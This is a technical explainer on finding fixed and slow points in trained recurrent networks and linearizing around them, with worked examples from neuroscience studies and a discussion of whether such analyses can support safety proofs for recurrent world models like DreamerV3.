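# Fixed-point and linearization analysis of trained recurrent networks

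## What the analysis is for and the ideas it needs

Fixed-point and linearization analysis is a way of working out how a trained recurrent neural network computes. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list at every time step from the previous list and a new input. Training adjusts the update rule until the outputs are right, but it does not explain why the rule works. To find out, the analyst treats the network as a dynamical system, which is a system whose present state determines its next state by a fixed rule. The analyst finds the states that the rule leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged, approximates the rule near each of them with a linear one, and uses these approximations to work out how the network stores and transforms information.

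The practice comes from computational neuroscience, where researchers use it as a tool for explanation. *JEDI* (2026), a recent method for inferring the dynamics behind neural activity, includes a fixed-point search both for a network trained on a memory task and for recordings from motor cortex. The simplified descriptions this analysis produces could also matter for AI safety. Recurrent networks can serve AI agents as models of their surroundings, and some researchers want to prove safety properties relative to such models. It is much easier to prove something about a handful of linear systems than about thousands of coupled nonlinear units. Whether the proof also holds for the original network depends on conditions that an explanation doesn't have to meet.

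### The network as a repeated map

A recurrent network updates its state according to h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)), where h is the state, with one number per unit, u is the input, and F is the map learned in training. Running the network means applying F repeatedly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural architectures, defines the state as the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines the future without needing the past.

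When the input u is held constant, a fixed point is a state h* that the map leaves unchanged, h* = F(h*, u), so a network that starts there stays there. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a study of recurrent networks trained to classify what a user wants, uses the same condition. Each constant input defines its own map, so a fixed point under one input need not be a fixed point under another. A slow point is a state that the map moves so little that the network stays almost unchanged over the length of the task. Analysts find both kinds of point by minimizing the speed, which is the size of the step F(h, u) − h.

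Behavior near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of F with respect to the state. If the state is a small displacement δ from the fixed point, the displacement is about Jδ one step later and about J²δ two steps later. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so after t steps the displacement has been multiplied by λᵗ. The modulus of λ is its absolute value or, if λ is complex, its distance from zero in the complex plane. The displacement dies away if the modulus is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If the modulus is exactly 1, the linear approximation is not enough to determine whether the displacement shrinks or grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate as the displacement shrinks or grows.

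A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues have modulus below 1, meaning every nearby state converges to it. It is a repeller if all the moduli exceed 1, and a saddle if some are below 1 and others above. Near a saddle, states move toward the point along some directions and away from it along others. A larger set of states, such as a cycle that the network repeats forever, is also called an attractor if nearby states converge to it. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states that converge to it.

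Much of the neuroscience literature instead writes the network as a differential equation. Sussillo and Barak do this in *Opening the Black Box*, the 2013 paper that set out the technique. Their F gives the velocity of the state, a fixed point is a state where F is zero, and stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. They correctly note that the method applies to discrete-time networks without difficulty, but the two stability tests are easy to mix up. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means decay in a map and growth in a differential equation, while an eigenvalue of −2 means growth in a map and decay in a differential equation.

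### A network that stores one bit

The smallest useful example has a single unit:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed a tanh unit as a minimal case of a network that has to retain information.

With u = 0, the fixed points are the three solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are zero and about ±0.9575. The Jacobian is now a single number, the slope of the map, and at these fixed points it equals 2(1 − h²). At zero the slope is 2, so small displacements double at each step and the point repels. At ±0.9575 the slope is about 0.166, so small displacements shrink to about a sixth at each step and both points attract. If the unit starts at 0.1, its next states are 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957. The last three are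 about 0.0211, 0.0037 and 0.0006 below the attractor, so the distance shrinks by close to the predicted factor at each step.

For this unit, we can work out where every start leads, not just a few sampled ones. For every h between 0 and 0.9575, tanh(2h) is larger than h, and for every h above 0.9575 it is smaller. Since tanh is an increasing function, the state can't jump across the attractor. So every positive start converges to 0.9575 and, by symmetry, every negative start converges to −0.9575. The two basins are the positive and the negative numbers, with zero as the border, and the unit stores one bit, the sign of its state. A brief input can change the bit. From −0.9575, a single step with u = 2 gives tanh(0.085), which is about 0.085, and from there the state rises to the positive attractor without further input. If the weight were positive but no larger than 1, instead of 2, zero would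 be the only fixed point and the unit could not store the bit indefinitely.

A single unit cannot have a saddle, but two uncoupled copies of it have four. One is the state (0.9575, 0), whose eigenvalues are 0.166 and 2, so it attracts in the first unit's direction and repels in the second's. The pair has nine fixed points: four attractors that store two bits, four saddles on the borders between the attractors' basins, and a repeller at the origin.

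### Designed memories and trained ones

The idea of memory as an attractor predates the practice of searching for attractors. In the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, a rule sets the connections directly from the patterns to be stored. This is usually the Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. The connections define an energy for every state. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes how the network lowers that energy step by step and moves toward the basin of the closest attractor. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes how biophysicists have since used the same model to study, among other things, cell identity and the representation of space in the hippocampus. Because the designer chose the basic mechanism of such a network, nobody needs to reverse-engineer it.

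Researchers who train a network choose the target behaviour and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't design the resulting mechanism. *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a page from Barak's laboratory, compares this to knowing roughly how evolution works without understanding the biology of a particular organism.

Sussillo and Barak's first large example shows how much a trained network can differ from one designed by hand for the same task. They trained a network of 1,000 units to hold three bits. Brief pulses on three input lines set three outputs to +1 or −1, and each output had to ignore the other two lines. An engineer could build this from three copies of the one-unit network above, given strong enough pulses, and would get eight attractors, twelve saddles with one unstable direction, six with two, and one repeller. The trained network also had eight attractors, one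 for each combination of bits, with saddles of one unstable direction between them. But some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them, and there were two further fixed points with four unstable directions each, for which Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use. The task required none of these extra fixed points, and an analyst working only from its description would not have predicted them.

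### Recurrent world models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment's state changes under an agent's actions. An agent that has one can try out actions in prediction before it takes them in reality. The best-known recurrent example is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built for an agent called PlaNet. It later became the core of the Dreamer family of agents. In the third generation, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, the central equations are:

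h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1))

z(t) ~ q(z | h(t), x(t)) when there is an observation x(t)

z(t) ~ p(z | h(t)) when the model runs ahead without observations

The vector h is the recurrent state, which f updates deterministically. The vector z is a random sample that represents what h does not determine about the current situation, and a is the action. When images are available, the encoder q samples z using the latest one. In imagination, where the agent learns its behaviour, the predictor p samples z from h alone. Other networks predict rewards and reconstruct images from h and z.

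In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues argued for having both parts because a purely random state has trouble carrying information over many steps. A purely deterministic recurrent network can represent only one future, and it makes it easy for a planner (the procedure that searches for actions with high predicted reward) to exploit the model's inaccuracies. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) also describes h as representing long-term structure in time and z as representing uncertainty.

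Fixed-point analysis can be applied here by freezing z and a and treating them as the input u, which turns f into the map F defined above. An attractor under a constant action would then represent a situation that the model predicts will last, such as a robot lying on the floor. Two features of DreamerV3 make this difficult. First, f is a gated recurrent unit, in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step, and it has between 1,024 and 12,288 recurrent units depending on the model's size. Second, z keeps changing. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the probabilities of every random variable in z, so even when the model gives one value the highest probability it can, the variable has a chance of nearly 1 percent per step of taking another. The state of the imagined world, which Al Mubasher and Awad define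 as the pair of h and z, therefore never fully settles.

DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, but an episode of its Minecraft task can last 36,000 steps. Training therefore shapes the long-run behavior of the recurrent state only indirectly. Attractors and their basins describe this long-run behavior.

Recurrence is no longer the default for new world models. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses a transformer, which looks back over a window of past steps instead of carrying a recurrent state. Other recent models use the encoding of a single video frame as their state. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) contrasts these models with the RSSM, whose h can gather information from any number of past frames, and treats a return to a full recurrent state as a valid but heavier fix. The case for analysing recurrent world models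 therefore rests on DreamerV3 and its relatives, and analysts would have to adapt the tools to study the newest systems.

### Explanations and sound abstractions

The demand for proofs comes from a different community. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a safety-critical AI system should have a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They object that testing finds only the failures someone happens to trigger. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Relying on test results also means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, and a capable system may itself change the conditions. *Foundation World Models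 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes a related case for world models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable".

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety they would give if they worked. On their scale, which starts at 0, a trained black-box simulator such as an RSSM is at level 1. Level 4 models are formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Fixed-point analysis is normally held to a much lower standard than proof, although it seems to offer a way to move above level 1 by making a black box inspectable.

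Sussillo and Barak hypothesize that linear systems around fixed and slow points near typical network trajectories can give insight into how the network computes. This is the right aim for a neuroscientist, since typical trajectories are what the network does, but it leaves out states that matter for safety. A planner searches for actions that score well in the model, and as the PlaNet work warned, it can score well by exploiting the model's errors. Those errors may occur far from any trajectory that the analyst examined.

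A sound abstraction is a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original, within a stated error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version without the error term. The original dynamics f maps each state to a probability distribution over next states, the simpler dynamics g does the same on a smaller set of abstract states, and a relation a links each original state to the abstract states that may stand for it. They require f∘a ⪯ a∘g, where composition is read from left to right. This means that any result of stepping the original and then abstracting must also be a possible result of abstracting first and then stepping the simpler model. The same definition can allow for error if a links each state to every abstract state within the permitted distance.

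The one-unit network is small enough to check by hand. Its range can be divided into three boxes: low, from −1 to −0.9; high, from 0.9 to 1; and middle, for everything in between. If the input can take any value between −0.3 and 0.3 at each step, the worst case from the high box is h = 0.9 with u = −0.3. The next state is then tanh(1.5), about 0.905, which is still in the high box. By symmetry, a state in the low box also stays there. The simple model allows a move from the middle box to any box. This three-state model is sound, and it proves that once the state is in the low or high box, the stored bit survives forever. If we replace the exact state with "high", we still know its value to within 0.1.

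The ordinary explanation, that the unit rests at one of two values, is correct and more informative about the mechanism, but it has no error bound. A unit that starts at 0.001 needs ten steps to get more than halfway to the attractor, and the number of steps grows without limit as the start gets closer to zero, so no fixed number of steps makes the two-value description accurate for every nonzero start. Small errors in a world model also add up over time. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step supports a guarantee of only (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, which is about 37 percent when ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000.

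The explanation also leaves out the effect of inputs. If the permitted range is widened to include −2, the unit can leave the high box in one step, so the three-state model has to permit that move and the proof no longer holds. Larger networks can depend even more heavily on their input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks trained to imitate processes that hop at random between a few hidden states. Without input, each basic mechanism has a single fixed point, and someone who analysed only that condition would conclude that it only comes to rest. The computation depends on random input, which pushes the state off that point and keeps it circling, in wider orbits as the variance of the input grows. The hops happen during this circling.

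A model that permits every move from every state is sound, but we can't use it to prove anything, so the challenge is to make the simple model restrictive enough to be useful. A sound abstraction of an RSSM would let us extend a proof about the simple model only to the trained simulator. Extending it further to the physical world, which is the step level 4 is about, would need separate evidence.

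## Finding fixed points and slow points numerically

Fixed-point analysis starts with finding the network's fixed points. For the one-unit network, we found them by solving h = tanh(2h). A trained network has hundreds or thousands of coupled equations like this, which nobody can solve by hand, so analysts search for solutions with a numerical optimizer. Sussillo and Barak set out the basic search, and later work mostly follows it with small changes.

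### The procedure

1. Freeze the weights, so that F no longer changes.
2. Fix the input u at a constant value, often zero. Each value of u needs its own search.
3. Define q(h) = ½|F(h, u) − h|², which is half the squared speed. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else.
4. Run the network on its task and collect states that it passes through. These are the starting states.
5. From each starting state, let an optimizer change h so that q gets smaller.
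6. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen threshold.
7. Merge end points that lie very close together. Many searches lead to the same fixed point, and each stops slightly short of it.
8. Discard outliers, meaning end points far from every state that the network visits.

Some papers call q the energy, because the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass is also half its squared speed. For a network written as a differential equation, F is already the velocity, so q is ½|F|².

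### Why running the network misses saddles

The obvious alternative is to run the network until its state stops changing. This finds attractors, unless the network ends up in a cycle or in chaos. Running the dynamics backward, when possible, finds repellers. Neither method reliably finds saddles, because a saddle repels nearby states in some direction whether time runs forward or backward. For example, two uncoupled copies of the one-unit network have a saddle at (0.9575, 0). If the second unit starts at 0.000001 instead of exactly 0, its value roughly doubles at every step, and after about 20 steps the state is well on its way to an attractor. If we run the pair backward, the second unit moves toward 0, but any error in the first unit grows about sixfold per step.

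Minimizing q avoids this problem. Around a typical fixed point, q rises in every direction, whether the dynamics attract or repel there. From (0.8, 0.3), the network goes to the attractor at (0.9575, 0.9575), while gradient descent on q with small steps goes to the saddle at (0.9575, 0). For each unit, q has a local maximum at 0.4407, so descent takes a unit that starts between 0 and 0.4407 to 0, and one that starts above 0.4407 to 0.9575.

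The result therefore depends on where the minimizations start. In a two-dimensional example with two attractors, Sussillo and Barak treated the location of a saddle as unknown. They started several minimizations from points on trajectories that seemed to pass near the saddle, and two of the minimizations reached it.

### Ghosts

An optimizer stops where the gradient of q is zero, and this can happen away from fixed points. For a map, the gradient is

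∇q = (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, u) − h)

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks the transpose. It can vanish in three ways. The step F(h, u) − h may be zero, which makes h a fixed point. The whole matrix J − I may be zero, which is very unlikely in a large network. Or the step may be nonzero but point in a direction that the transposed matrix sends to zero. For this J needs only a single eigenvalue equal to 1, and Sussillo and Barak report that it tends to be the most common cause of local minima in recurrent networks.

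They call a local minimum with q above zero a ghost. It often marks a place where fixed points would exist if the parameters were slightly different. Their example is a pair of differential equations with one parameter a, where a dot means rate of change:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

Setting both rates to zero gives (x₁ − ½)² = −a. When a is negative, there are two fixed points, an attractor and a saddle. As a rises to 0, they approach each other and merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. When a is positive, there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where it equals a²/4.

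The Jacobian at this ghost has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 0, along (1, 1), and −2, along (1, −1). The preprint gives −√2 for the second, but the eigenvalues must sum to the trace, which is −2. Since this is a differential equation, −2 means rapid decay, while 0 means that the linear part neither attracts nor repels. Only the small velocity at the ghost itself, −a/2 in each coordinate, remains along (1, 1). Nearby states therefore collapse onto a common path and drift slowly along it, even though no fixed point exists.

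The one-unit network can also have a ghost. When a constant input u rises above about 0.5328, the negative attractor and the repeller merge and disappear, leaving only the positive attractor. At u = 0.533, q has a local minimum near h = −0.707, where its value is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A state that starts below this point needs roughly 300 steps to get past it, so the unit can still hold a negative bit there for a 20-step task but not for a 1,000-step one. Sussillo and Barak include slow points in the analysis because few realistic tasks require infinite memory and because, with noise, a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one.

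### The 3-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak's 3-bit memory network, which they call a 3-bit flip-flop, has 1,000 randomly connected tanh units and three outputs that feed back into them. Training changed only the output weights. To find the fixed points, they ran the network through all 24 possible switches of a single bit, picked 600 states at random from these trajectories, and minimized q starting from each state, with the input set to zero. They found 26 distinct fixed points: the eight attractors, the two points with four unstable directions, and 16 saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

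From starting points just off a saddle, along its unstable direction, the network's state ran to the attractors that store the memories. This shows that the saddles lie between attractors, but not that the state passes near them when the network switches memories. An input pulse drives that switch, and it could in principle carry the state across the boundary between basins of attraction at a point away from the saddles.

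To test whether the saddle mediates the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), Sussillo and Barak varied the pulse amplitude in small increments from 0 to its normal value of 1. As the amplitude increased, the trajectories came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over and settled at the new attractor. This is good evidence that the saddle mediates this switch, but it covers only one of the 24 switches, and the closest approaches came from pulses weaker than those the network normally receives.

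### Thresholds, starting states and optimizers

Later studies use the same q on many kinds of networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, searched networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, searched networks that classify users' requests. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, worked with memory networks whose connections they shaped using brain scans. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks that switch between rhythms of different frequency.

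| Study | Starting states | End points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, flip-flop | 600 visited states | q near the optimizer's tolerance, 10⁻³⁰ |
| Maheswaranathan and Sussillo | 10,000 visited states | step much smaller than the linear term |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | over 25,000 visited states | q below 10⁻⁸ |
| Abulikemu and colleagues | 1,000 visited states per memory period | the 100 with the lowest q |
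| Yamaguti and Nakamura | mean state of a rhythm and five noisy copies | q below 10⁻¹⁰ |

A threshold on q is easier to judge when converted into movement. If q is 10⁻⁸, the speed is √(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 0.00014 per step, so the state would move by 0.14 in 1,000 steps at that speed. If q is 10⁻¹⁵, it would move by less than 0.0001. The right threshold depends on how long the network has to remember something and how precisely. *JEDI*, for example, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for the memory task and 10⁻⁹ for the motor-cortex recordings.

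Thresholds from different papers are also hard to compare. Yamaguti and Nakamura leave out the factor ½ in q. Because q is a sum over units, a larger network has a larger q for the same movement per unit. Many networks also move only a fraction of the way toward their new state at each step. Abulikemu and colleagues use a fraction of 0.2, which makes q 0.04 times as large as with the full step. With 100 units in single precision, rounding errors alone can leave q at around 10⁻¹³, so a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ requires double precision.

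Two of the studies don't use a fixed threshold. Abulikemu and colleagues keep the 100 slowest points from each memory period for their stability analysis. This rule returns 100 points even if the network has no slow points, so the values of q are also needed, and Abulikemu and colleagues do compare average q across networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo require the step at a point to be much smaller than the linear term of the approximation around it. I think this criterion suits the analysis better, since the purpose of finding a slow point is to linearize there.

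The choice of optimizer matters most along slow directions. Along a direction where J has eigenvalue λ, the curvature of q is roughly (1 − λ)², which is only 0.0001 when λ is 0.99. Plain gradient descent, which Abulikemu and colleagues used, barely moves along such a direction. Directions with eigenvalues near 1 also hold memories, and searches that stop early along one of them can look like a continuum of slow points. Methods that take curvature into account make faster progress. Yamaguti and Nakamura used L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients. Sussillo and Barak used the Gauss-Newton approximation, which computes the curvature from the Jacobian alone and leaves out a term proportional to the step. The approximation becomes exact at a fixed point but not at a ghost, where the step isn't zero.

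The point at which the optimizer stops also affects what it finds. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to hold two graded values. They found two points with q around 10⁻²¹ when they ran the minimization as far as it would go. When they stopped each search as soon as q fell below a cutoff, which they varied between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴, they found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The network stores its two values on this sheet, which the full minimization alone would not have revealed.

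In 2018 Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that finds and characterizes fixed points in networks built with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, so analysts don't have to write the search themselves. The *JEDI* search used a modified version. A shared toolbox makes searches easier to repeat, but users still have to choose thresholds and starting states that suit their network.

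### Directional fibers

Katz and Reggia proposed a different kind of search in 2018, which follows a curve instead of descending on q. Pick a direction c in the state space and consider all the states where the network's step points along c or exactly against it:

F(h, u) − h = αc for some number α

For n units this gives n equations in n + 1 unknowns, the n entries of h and the number α, so the solutions usually form curves. Katz and Reggia call the set of solutions a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on it, whatever the choice of c, because at a fixed point the equation holds with α = 0. The algorithm starts at a state on the fiber, moves along it in small steps, corrects the state back onto the curve after each step, and records a fixed point whenever α passes through zero. The method does not depend on stability, so it can find saddles as well as attractors.

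For the two uncoupled units and c = (1, 2), the fiber is one unbroken curve. It runs from the region where both values are large and negative, through all nine fixed points, to the region where both are large and positive, so following it once finds them all. With c = (1, 1), parts of the fiber cross each other, and the algorithm may follow the wrong branch at a crossing. In larger networks, the fiber can also consist of several separate curves, and following one doesn't lead to the fixed points on the others.

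### Errors and how to check for them

If the list of fixed points changes with the threshold, it may reflect the analyst's settings more than the network. The one-unit ghost at u = 0.533 counts as a fixed point with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ but not with 10⁻¹⁰. Even at 10⁻²¹, Sussillo and Barak could not rule out that the two points in their averaging network were ghosts, and they called them fixed points because the difference had no practical effect. One check is to repeat the selection at several thresholds and see whether the number of points changes. Another is to run the network from each candidate for longer than the task lasts. When Sussillo and Barak ran the averaging network from its slow points for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 for a normal trial, they saw the slow drift along the sheet.

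Merging can also change the count, because too large a merging distance joins separate fixed points, such as an attractor and a saddle that are about to collide in a bifurcation. Comparing the Jacobians first helps, because two points with different numbers of unstable directions can't be the same point. On a continuum of slow points, the number left after merging depends mainly on the merging distance, so it isn't meaningful in itself.

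Some fixed points are real but lie far from the states the network visits. Sussillo and Barak also trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a different constant input for each. They found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation for every frequency, but for the four slowest they found another one outside the trajectory. They set these extra points aside because the central ones fitted the mechanism they saw at the other 47 frequencies. To check for such points, we can measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest visited state and compare it with the size of the trajectory. A strict cutoff on this distance could also discard the central fixed points that explained the oscillations, since they too were far from the visited states. A safety proof should still include the outliers, because a planner may reach them.

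Missed fixed points are the hardest error to notice. Yamaguti and Nakamura started six searches close to the mean state of each rhythm, and all six converged to the same fixed point. As they note, this suggests that the point is isolated in its neighbourhood. The result does not rule out fixed points elsewhere. The usual check is to add starting states, including noisy ones and ones far from the trajectories, until no new fixed points turn up.

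Counting the fixed points can reveal that a search missed some. The equations of the flip-flop network have no constant term when the input is zero, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so the zero state is a fixed point and the negative of any fixed point is also one. The nonzero fixed points therefore come in pairs, and the zero state makes the total odd if it is finite, so the 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found can't be all of them.

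A result from topology gives a stricter test that doesn't need this symmetry. It applies to continuous-time networks of this type, with units that saturate as tanh does. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. If no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, the sum over all of them is exactly 1. For three separate one-bit memories, the sum is 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, as required. The fixed points found in the trained flip-flop give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, so at least seven are missing. This matters little for the explanation of how the network switches, which relies on points near its trajectories, but a proof that assumed a complete list would fail.

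The number of fixed points must normally be odd for the networks of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues as well. In one network with 10 gated units, they found 12: five attractors, six saddles with one unstable direction and one saddle with more. Either the search missed a fixed point or one of the 12 is only a slow point, which their threshold allows. Passing the test would not prove that a list is complete, since missing points can cancel out in the sum. Proving completeness requires an exact enumeration, which is possible for some kinds of network.

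## Linearizing around the points and reading off the computation

Fixed and slow points show where a network can rest, but not what it does with its inputs. To learn this, analysts approximate the network near each point with a linear system, which they can solve exactly. The system's eigenvalues and eigenvectors show which parts of the input the network keeps, for how long, and where in state space.

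### The local linear system

Take a point h* and the constant input u* for which the search found it. Write the current state as h* + δ(t) and the current input as u* + ε(t). A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

h(t+1) ≈ F(h*, u*) + Jδ(t) + Bε(t)

Here J is the Jacobian with respect to the state, as before, and B is the input Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of F with respect to the input. Both depend on the chosen point. Subtracting h* from each side gives the local linear system:

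δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t) + Bε(t) + c, where c = F(h*, u*) − h*

The constant c is the step that the network takes from h* itself, so it is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. Sussillo and Barak found it negligible in their networks but kept it for correctness. Over 1,000 steps, its accumulated effect stays below 2c along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 but reaches 1,000c along a direction with eigenvalue 1. The constant therefore matters most along directions with eigenvalues near 1, which are the ones that hold memories.

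For the one-unit network with u* = 0, the input Jacobian is 1 − h². At the positive attractor, the local system is

δ(t+1) ≈ 0.166δ(t) + 0.083u(t)

At zero, the linearized update is δ(t+1) ≈ 2δ(t) + u(t). A small input moves the unit twelve times as far at zero as at the attractor, because tanh is nearly flat at the attractor. This flatness protects the stored bit from small inputs.

Neither linear system describes the switch on its own. If the unit is at 0.9575 and receives u = −2, the system at the attractor predicts that the state will fall to about 0.79 and then return, but the unit actually goes to −0.085. From there, the system at zero correctly predicts that the displacement from zero will roughly double at each step, taking the unit toward the negative attractor.

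### Time constants and frequencies

An eigenvector with its eigenvalue is called a mode. Without a change in the input, and ignoring c, each mode evolves independently of the others and changes in size by the factor |λ|ᵗ over t steps. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) and solving for τ gives the time constant:

τ = −1/ln|λ|

This is the number of steps the mode takes to shrink to 1/e (about 37 percent) of its size. If |λ| is above 1, the formula gives a negative number, and its absolute value is the number of steps the mode takes to grow by a factor of e. A complex pair |λ|e^(±iθ) also rotates the state by θ radians per step, so a full turn takes 2π/θ steps.

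| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.166 | 0.56 steps | almost gone after two steps |
| 0.99 | 99.5 steps | slow decay |
| 1 | infinite | no decay or growth, to first order |
| 0.9 ± 0.1i | 10 steps | decaying rotation, one turn in 57 steps |
| 2 | −1.44 steps | doubles at each step |

For a differential equation, an eigenvalue a + bi gives a time constant of −1/a and a frequency of b radians per unit of time.

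### Left and right eigenvectors

The usual eigenvectors, those for which Jr = λr, are called right eigenvectors. J also has left eigenvectors, for which ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. Provided that J has a full set of eigenvectors, as almost every matrix does, we can scale them so that ℓᵀr = 1 within each mode. An input change ε then produces the displacement Bε at first, and k steps later

JᵏBε = Σ λᵏ (ℓᵀBε) r

where the sum runs over all modes. The number ℓᵀBε is how much of the input enters the mode, λᵏ is how much of that remains after k steps, and r is the direction in which the result moves the state.

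The left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in different directions. Suppose that J has rows (1, 0.4) and (0, 0.2). The mode with eigenvalue 1 has r = (1, 0) and ℓ = (1, 0.5), so the network stores the memory in the first unit, but inputs to both units contribute to it. If an input moves the state by (0, 1), the displacement becomes (0.4, 0.2), (0.48, 0.04) and (0.496, 0.008) over the next three steps, and the first unit's displacement approaches 0.5. An input that moves the state by (1, −2) initially changes the first unit by 1, twice that lasting change, but ℓᵀ(1, −2) = 0, so the displacement shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step and decays to zero. An analyst who looked only at r would wrongly expect the second input to leave the stronger memory.

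### Sine waves and moving averages

Sussillo and Barak's sine generator is a good test of whether eigenvalues explain what a network does, because its trajectories stay far from its fixed points. The 200-unit network had 51 target frequencies, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. Each fixed point in the middle of an oscillation had two unstable directions, which formed a complex pair, and 198 stable ones.

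The imaginary part of the unstable pair closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. Sussillo and Barak plot the match but don't give an error. They also investigated why the approximation worked so far from the fixed points, and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every trajectory.

The linearization explains the wave's frequency but not its amplitude. A linear system with an unstable pair of complex eigenvalues spirals outward forever, while the trained network settles into a wave of amplitude 1, so the nonlinear terms must stop the growth.

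The 100-unit moving-average network received one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, and a second input marked when a pulse was present. At every slow point on the network's two-dimensional sheet, two modes had eigenvalues near zero and the other 98 decayed quickly. In a differential equation, a mode with an eigenvalue near zero changes very slowly, so these two modes can hold the two pulse values.

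Sussillo and Barak then tried to replace the network with a chain of local linear systems. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. They chose this value as a compromise, because slower points give more accurate linear systems but cover the sheet less well. At each time step, they computed the next state using the linear system, including its constant term, at the slow point nearest to the current state.

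When a new pulse arrives, the network has to make two transfers. The previous pulse becomes the older of the two stored values, and the new pulse takes its place. The mean squared difference between the chain and the full network was 0.074 for the first transfer and 0.0067 for the second. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.08, for pulses between −1 and 1. The full network's own mean squared error on the task was around 10⁻⁷.

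The chain also depended on the full network, which Sussillo and Barak ran during each pulse because the pulses were strong. They started the chain only when the pulse ended. The experiment supports their account of how the state settles back onto the sheet, but the chain is much too inaccurate to replace the network, and it leaves out the response to the pulse itself.

A similar sheet appears in networks that estimate the position of a point from noisy observations. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to report on which side of several lines a hidden point lay. When the hidden point lay in two dimensions, the fixed points covered a two-dimensional sheet, and linearizing at each of them gave two modes that barely decayed.

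To check what the sheet stored, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to read the point's coordinates from the network's state. They fitted it on three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth, where it explained a median of 96 percent of the variance across five networks, compared with 97 percent when they fitted it on all four. The sheet did not form when they trained a network without input noise. One noiseless observation is enough to determine which side of each line the point is on, so the network does not need to average observations or track distances to the lines.

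### Counting positive and negative words

The tasks so far were artificial. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the same analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four architectures on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews. One was a plain recurrent network, and the other three had learned gates: the LSTM (long short-term memory), the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the update gate network.

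For each architecture, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points with the input set to zero. The points lay along a curve, and the main direction of the curve matched the readout weights, which turn the state into a prediction. A position on the curve therefore corresponds to a degree of positive or negative sentiment. They call this a line attractor, which is a one-dimensional continuous attractor.

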